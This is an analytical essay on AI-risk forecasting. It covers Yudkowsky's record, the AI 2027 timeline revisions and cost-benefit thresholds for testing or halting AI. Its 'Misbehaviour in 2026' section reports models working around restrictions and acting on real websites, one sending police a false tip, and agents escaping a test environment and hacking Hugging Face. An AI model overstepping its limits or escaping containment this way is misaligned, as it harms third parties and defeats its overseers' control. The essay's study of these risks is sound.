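Yudkowsky has been making predictions for longer than almost anyone else in the debate. In 2022, he wrote that humanity could only hope to "die with dignity". Later that year, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

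Garfinkel began with the failed nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky last updated when he was about twenty. In 2001 Yudkowsky also expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement who had some deep insights and needed little computing power. Their AI would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. Hanson thought that computing power and data would matter more, which fits later progress much better. (Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.)

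Yudkowsky was partly right in that debate. His idea that AI would improve itself has held up better than his account of where it would happen and how suddenly. AI now speeds up AI research, as he expected, but it does so inside companies with huge amounts of computing power.

Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full review of his record would look better. He later wrote that he should have either dropped the essay's overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. He estimated the risk himself at a low to middle single-digit percentage, so he wasn't using that record to dismiss the danger.

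Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that most people have no embarrassing record because they never made any big claims. Yudkowsky had helped identify the problem, and many researchers later moved towards his views. Ngo therefore recommended giving Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight while correcting for overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker can still be bad at assigning probabilities.

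Ngo's advice is good for someone deciding which arguments to study, but someone deciding how to divide money between pandemics and AI needs the probability itself. Rohin Shah, who also studies AI safety, pointed out that if AI were 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity would make a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the risk were below 50%, preventing the pandemic would make a lasting difference in more than half of cases. Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to accept a probability close to 100%.

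### The *AI 2027* forecasts

Most people who fear AI avoid giving detailed dates, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave many. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarized the scenario as one in which AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then speed up AI research so much in 2027 that superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They had predicted, for example, that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing real software by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above their forecast. These are good results for such a detailed scenario, even allowing for the fact that they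 chose how to grade it.

Their dates first moved later and then earlier again.

| When they forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI, with median dates from 2028 to 2032 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
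| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything |

The April changes come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August changes come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The sharpest revision followed a METR report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. That was five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

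The authors published each change with its reasons, and the changes went in both directions, as they should when evidence is mixed. This is evidence against the objection critics could make, that the forecast changes whenever it looks wrong. The 4% is a more serious problem because it shows that their model was badly overconfident about how slowly things would go. A model that was wrong about August to November might also be wrong about 2027. The authors had several explanations for the failure and couldn't choose between them.

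Others revised their forecasts at about the same time. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a forecasting group Sempere co-founded, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Many of these revisions were responses to the METR report, so we shouldn't count them as independent confirmations. METR thought the total speed-up at Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

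Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also separated the time until AI reaches some ability from the time until it takes over and the time until everyone is dead. The new dates are about abilities, so they leave less time to prepare for any danger but don't show what such an AI would do.

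### Misbehaviour in 2026

Forecasts about misbehaviour are harder to score because people have usually described it in general terms. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one of the company's models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, an incident that AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also covers. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

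Both worried researchers and Narayanan and Kapoor can say they expected this. Worried researchers have long argued that an AI given a goal will tend to treat restrictions as obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI systems would fail in minor ways long before anyone trusted them with important jobs. They think companies notice such failures and fix them, and Anthropic's response looks like an example.

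Suppose the worried side would have given a 90% chance to incidents like these by the end of 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor 70%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which would barely change anyone's mind. Someone who expected AI to do only what people told it to might have given 20%, and the ratio between the worried side and that person is 4.5. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence against complacency than for catastrophe. The false tip also gained the model nothing, so it isn't an example of an AI seeking power.

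OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, which fits the worried side's forecasts more closely. Researchers who fear a takeover have specifically predicted that AI would break out of containment. But people regained control, and a security expert with no interest in takeover theories might also have expected software that is good at hacking to escape.

Further incidents would tell us more if both sides said in advance what pattern they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look better if companies fix these problems and more capable models cause fewer of them, and worse if more capable models get round restrictions more often or hide what they have done. How quickly people notice also matters. Philadelphia's police complained that it took two months for them to learn about the false tip, which is a poor sign for anyone relying on small failures as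 early warnings.

Forecasters who think extinction very unlikely may still expect AI to do serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster and the median expert both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave a 70% chance, the experts 62%, and the public 35%.

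### From progress to catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe, AI has to become powerful enough, act against people's interests on a large scale, and defeat their attempts to stop it. Suppose a worried forecaster gives these steps probabilities of 90%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance of catastrophe. A sceptic who gives the steps 30%, 30% and 1% gets 0.09%.

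Now suppose that powerful AI arrives and does act against people. The worried forecaster was much closer than the sceptic on both events, but their forecasts now depend only on the last step, to which she gives a 50% chance and he gives 1%. His overall estimate has risen elevenfold, though he hasn't changed his mind about that step. Similarly, when the XPT's organizers asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%.

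The sceptic has been wrong twice, so he should also wonder whether his 1% is wrong. How much the earlier mistakes count against it depends on why he made them. If he assumed that AI was mostly hype, he probably imagined people fighting a much weaker machine than the one that arrived, and he should raise the 1% considerably. If he based the 1% on knowledge of armies, governments and the difficulty of killing people in remote places, his mistakes about benchmarks are much weaker evidence against it. AI experts have no special knowledge of those subjects, and superforecasters, who made their reputations largely on geopolitics, may have more.

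The worried forecaster's success has the same limitation. She may have understood AI better than the sceptic, or she may expect dramatic change everywhere, like the experts who overestimated carbon capture, and so look accurate whenever it happens. To tell which, we would need her forecasts on subjects where little happened and on whether AI incidents stay small.

Most short-run questions can't show which side forecasts better. The XPT's most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, although their forecasts of extinction differed widely. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves by nine to one, but people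 could still disagree about whether anyone can control it.

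## How much evidence should action require

Two people who give AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction may still disagree about whether to stop building it. One may think a halt would work and do little harm, while the other may think it would be ruinous and easy to evade.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster and *L* the loss it would cause. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* and still face an expected loss of (1 − *r*)*pL*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *C* is less than *rpL*, or

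*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied this to Aesop's fable, assuming that villagers who respond always save the flock. Each alarm takes six villagers away from an hour's work worth $10 each, so it costs $60. A wolf that isn't stopped kills three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false even if his probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

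Katja Grace uses the same reasoning to defend people who warn about AI. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if an attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted run up the hill, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for every attack they stop, or 49 if they save only half the flock each time. The boy lied, she points out, but people now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings too. Several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an early GPT model. She knows of nobody who did, but she regrets hurrying to say so, because doing so implies that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She worries that people who see real risks will keep quiet for fear of discrediting later warnings.

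Grace admits that this defence could excuse any number of alarms, since unlikely events usually don't happen whether or not the warning was sensible. She proposes scoring people and movements on their whole record of predictions. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers treat one morning without a wolf as proof that the boy's 5% was wrong. People who warn about AI could build a longer record by forecasting its smaller harms with probabilities and dates.

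### Testing models and halting development

Applying the threshold to AI requires a value for the loss. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use for safety rules. That is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The table therefore sets the loss at 180 years of output, treating output and consumption as equal, and counts only people alive today. The costs and effects of the measures are guesses, chosen to show how the threshold changes.

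| Measure | Cost, in years of output | Share of risk removed | Worth taking if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 0.001 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Ten-year halt that everyone obeys | 1 | 50% | 1.1% |
| The same halt, if AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | 2.4 | 50% | 2.6% |
| The same halt, if AI would have prevented all deaths | 14.6 | 50% | 16% |
| Ten-year halt that rivals ignore | 1 | 5% | 11% |

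The testing programme would cost the United States about $3 billion a year for ten years. Each halt costs a tenth of output every year. The third and fourth rows also count lives that better medicine might have saved, using the figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026).

The XPT's median AI expert, whose estimate is 3%, should support testing. Whether that expert should also support a halt depends on what AI would do for medicine and whether rivals would comply. The median superforecaster, whose estimate is 0.38%, should support only testing. At titotal's estimate of one in a million, neither measure is justified. If a measure would make a catastrophe more likely, *r* is negative and the measure isn't justified at any probability. A test could have this effect if a dangerous model passed it and people then trusted the model more.

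Jones finds that high spending on reducing AI risk can be justified without valuing future generations. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In his baseline model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output a year for a 1% risk of extinction from AI over a decade, and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it.

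On the same assumptions, the best amount to spend under Jones's equation is zero if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollars reduce the risk too little to justify spending them. In the table, testing is worth its cost at a much lower risk only because a small sum is assumed to remove 5% of the danger. In Jones's model, that sum would remove about 0.035%. Nobody has measured the true figure, so people who agree about the danger can still differ by a factor of more than a hundred about the value of working on it.

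### What a delay costs

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will die anyway without some medical revolution. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

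The 97% limit depends on a medical benefit that is at least as speculative as the danger. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also said, in reply to a critic, that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

His fuller models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. The best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. For many settings he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

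These models count only people who already exist, a restriction Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse all things considered in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In 2003 he included future generations and found that even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely. The same probability of catastrophe can support a quick launch or a long wait, depending on whether future generations are counted.

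### Who has to prove the case

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should decide by expected costs alone. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing models openly, for instance, would burden the people and companies that benefit from open models, and officials would owe them a better reason than a forecaster's guess. The economist Tyler Cowen argued similarly in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

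Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible. Testing AI systems might be one such policy, since it can also find ordinary security flaws. They accept that forecasts used for lower-stakes policies don't have to convince every reasonable person, so their standard of proof rises with the burden a policy imposes, as the threshold does.

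One of their readers asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A measure that is worthwhile at zero risk may be far too weak at 10%. The principle also protects people only from the state. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they could reasonably reject its assurances too. Governments already put the burden of proof on the maker in some industries. For example, they require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

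Critics often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a probability of one in a thousand needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to reach 1%, but about 9,000 to reach 90%. The maxim is therefore a serious problem for Soares, who is nearly certain of disaster, and a much smaller one for someone who thinks a 1% risk justifies testing.

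It is unclear whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe or that it won't. No technology has ever ended humanity, but people have also never built something more capable than themselves and kept control of it. Which claim seems extraordinary depends on the reference class one chooses. The claim that the risk is below one in 10,000 also needs strong evidence, because it requires near certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

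### Pascal's wager

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. The threshold has the same weakness as Pascal's argument, because *C*/(*rL*) shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. A large enough loss therefore justifies any precaution, however unlikely the loss is. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that some people reason this way about AI, by including everyone who might ever be born in the loss.

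If the risk is 1% or 10%, the case for precautions doesn't depend on counting future generations. Most people would pay a good deal to avoid a 1% chance of dying, and a 10% risk to people alive today would justify a greater sacrifice than the obedient halt in the table. Drastic measures would be reasonable if a 1% estimate were well founded. Narayanan and Kapoor object that even an estimate that low would support such measures, but their underlying objection is that the estimate isn't well founded.

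If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, removing the risk entirely would be worth about $10 to each American at Jones's value of life, or $3.4 billion for the whole country. That could pay for some research. To justify the obedient halt at that probability, someone would have to value the future about 11,000 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. At one in a trillion, the multiple is 11 billion. The worry about Pascal's wager is justified here, because the case for halting depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined future rather than on evidence about AI.

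Halting AI development might itself cause extinction, for example by leaving people without an AI that could have stopped an engineered disease. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a trillion, nobody can say whether the chance that a halt causes extinction is larger or smaller, so we don't know whether to halt or hurry. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, such remote possibilities matter much less.

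### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen (2023) doesn't dispute that AI will transform society, but *There Is No Turning Back on AI* argues that nobody can foresee how, just as nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He thinks people who argue about the danger for long enough convince themselves it is real, partly because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways society might hold together.

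Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, and few people would find the uncertainty reassuring.

Alexander tries three ways to make sense of Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen means that the base rate of extinction is low, but then he has to defend his choice of reference class. Perhaps he means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, each 1% likely. By that method, imagining more kinds of friendly alien would lower the estimated danger from the starship. Or perhaps Cowen treats an unproven danger as no danger. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid outbreak, doctors said there was no evidence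 of the virus spreading between people, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. Someone torn equally between a 0.01% and a 10% chance of catastrophe should act on the average, about 5%. But ignorance isn't evidence of danger either, and a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* observed that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

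Cowen also argues that halting AI would do harm, and Alexander's reply doesn't address this. Cowen thinks the long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending with or without AI, so holding AI back wouldn't preserve it. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity. If the United States held back, China might take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. In the threshold's terms, he thinks a halt has a high *C* and a low *r*, and someone could believe that while taking the danger seriously. He supports research on aligning AI and has funded some of it. But he also expects the good to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says nobody can make.

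### What false alarms do to trust

The simple threshold doesn't account for people who stop responding after false alarms, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable. Roulston and Smith therefore modelled people who respond less often when more of the warnings are false. If protection costs 1% of the loss and people always respond, it is best to warn them once the probability reaches 1%. If false alarms put people off moderately, it can be better to wait until the probability is about 30%, which in the best case cuts the expected cost by more than half.

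Real people don't consistently behave like this. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed households within a month of severe weather and found that the odds of people protecting themselves were about 18% lower when their county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter) also found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's false alarm rate didn't predict whether they took protective action.

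The effect may be weak partly because people don't notice most false alarms. About 65% of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* describes a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. People who thought the warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate, but respondents' impressions had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm rate. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

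People seem to tire of alarms they can't miss. University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) describes a study that used phone locations to track responses to more than 3,000 air raid alerts. People responded less as the war went on, and the researchers estimated that a stronger response could have prevented 8–15% of casualties. They attributed the decline to people getting used to danger, not to false alarms alone. People responded much more strongly on days when the government made special announcements about the war. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a town in Washington State where a dam siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor would drive to the evacuation site, but nobody else came.

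Missed disasters, like false alarms, damage trust in forecasts. In an experiment described in Nautilus, people spent less on protection when forecasts often gave false alarms. When forecasts often missed dangers, people stopped believing the reassuring ones and spent more.

How officials word and explain a warning also affects how people respond. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), false alarms generally don't reduce people's response if people understand the basis for the warning. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research finding that people trust and follow weather warnings more when the warnings include a probability. Researchers who put the chance of AI catastrophe at, say, 10% and give their reasons may therefore lose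 less trust than those who say that AI will kill us all. But these studies concern familiar dangers, and nobody seems to have tested this for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

We can add lost trust to the threshold. Suppose a mistaken campaign for a halt would make governments five percentage points less likely to heed a later one that has a 10% chance of being right and would be equally effective. The expected damage is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of what the later halt could save, so the threshold for the first campaign rises from 1.1% to 1.6%. If a public campaign for testing did the same damage to later calls for testing, its threshold would rise from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Officials can avoid most of that damage by making tests routine, since then no one has to announce that disaster is near.
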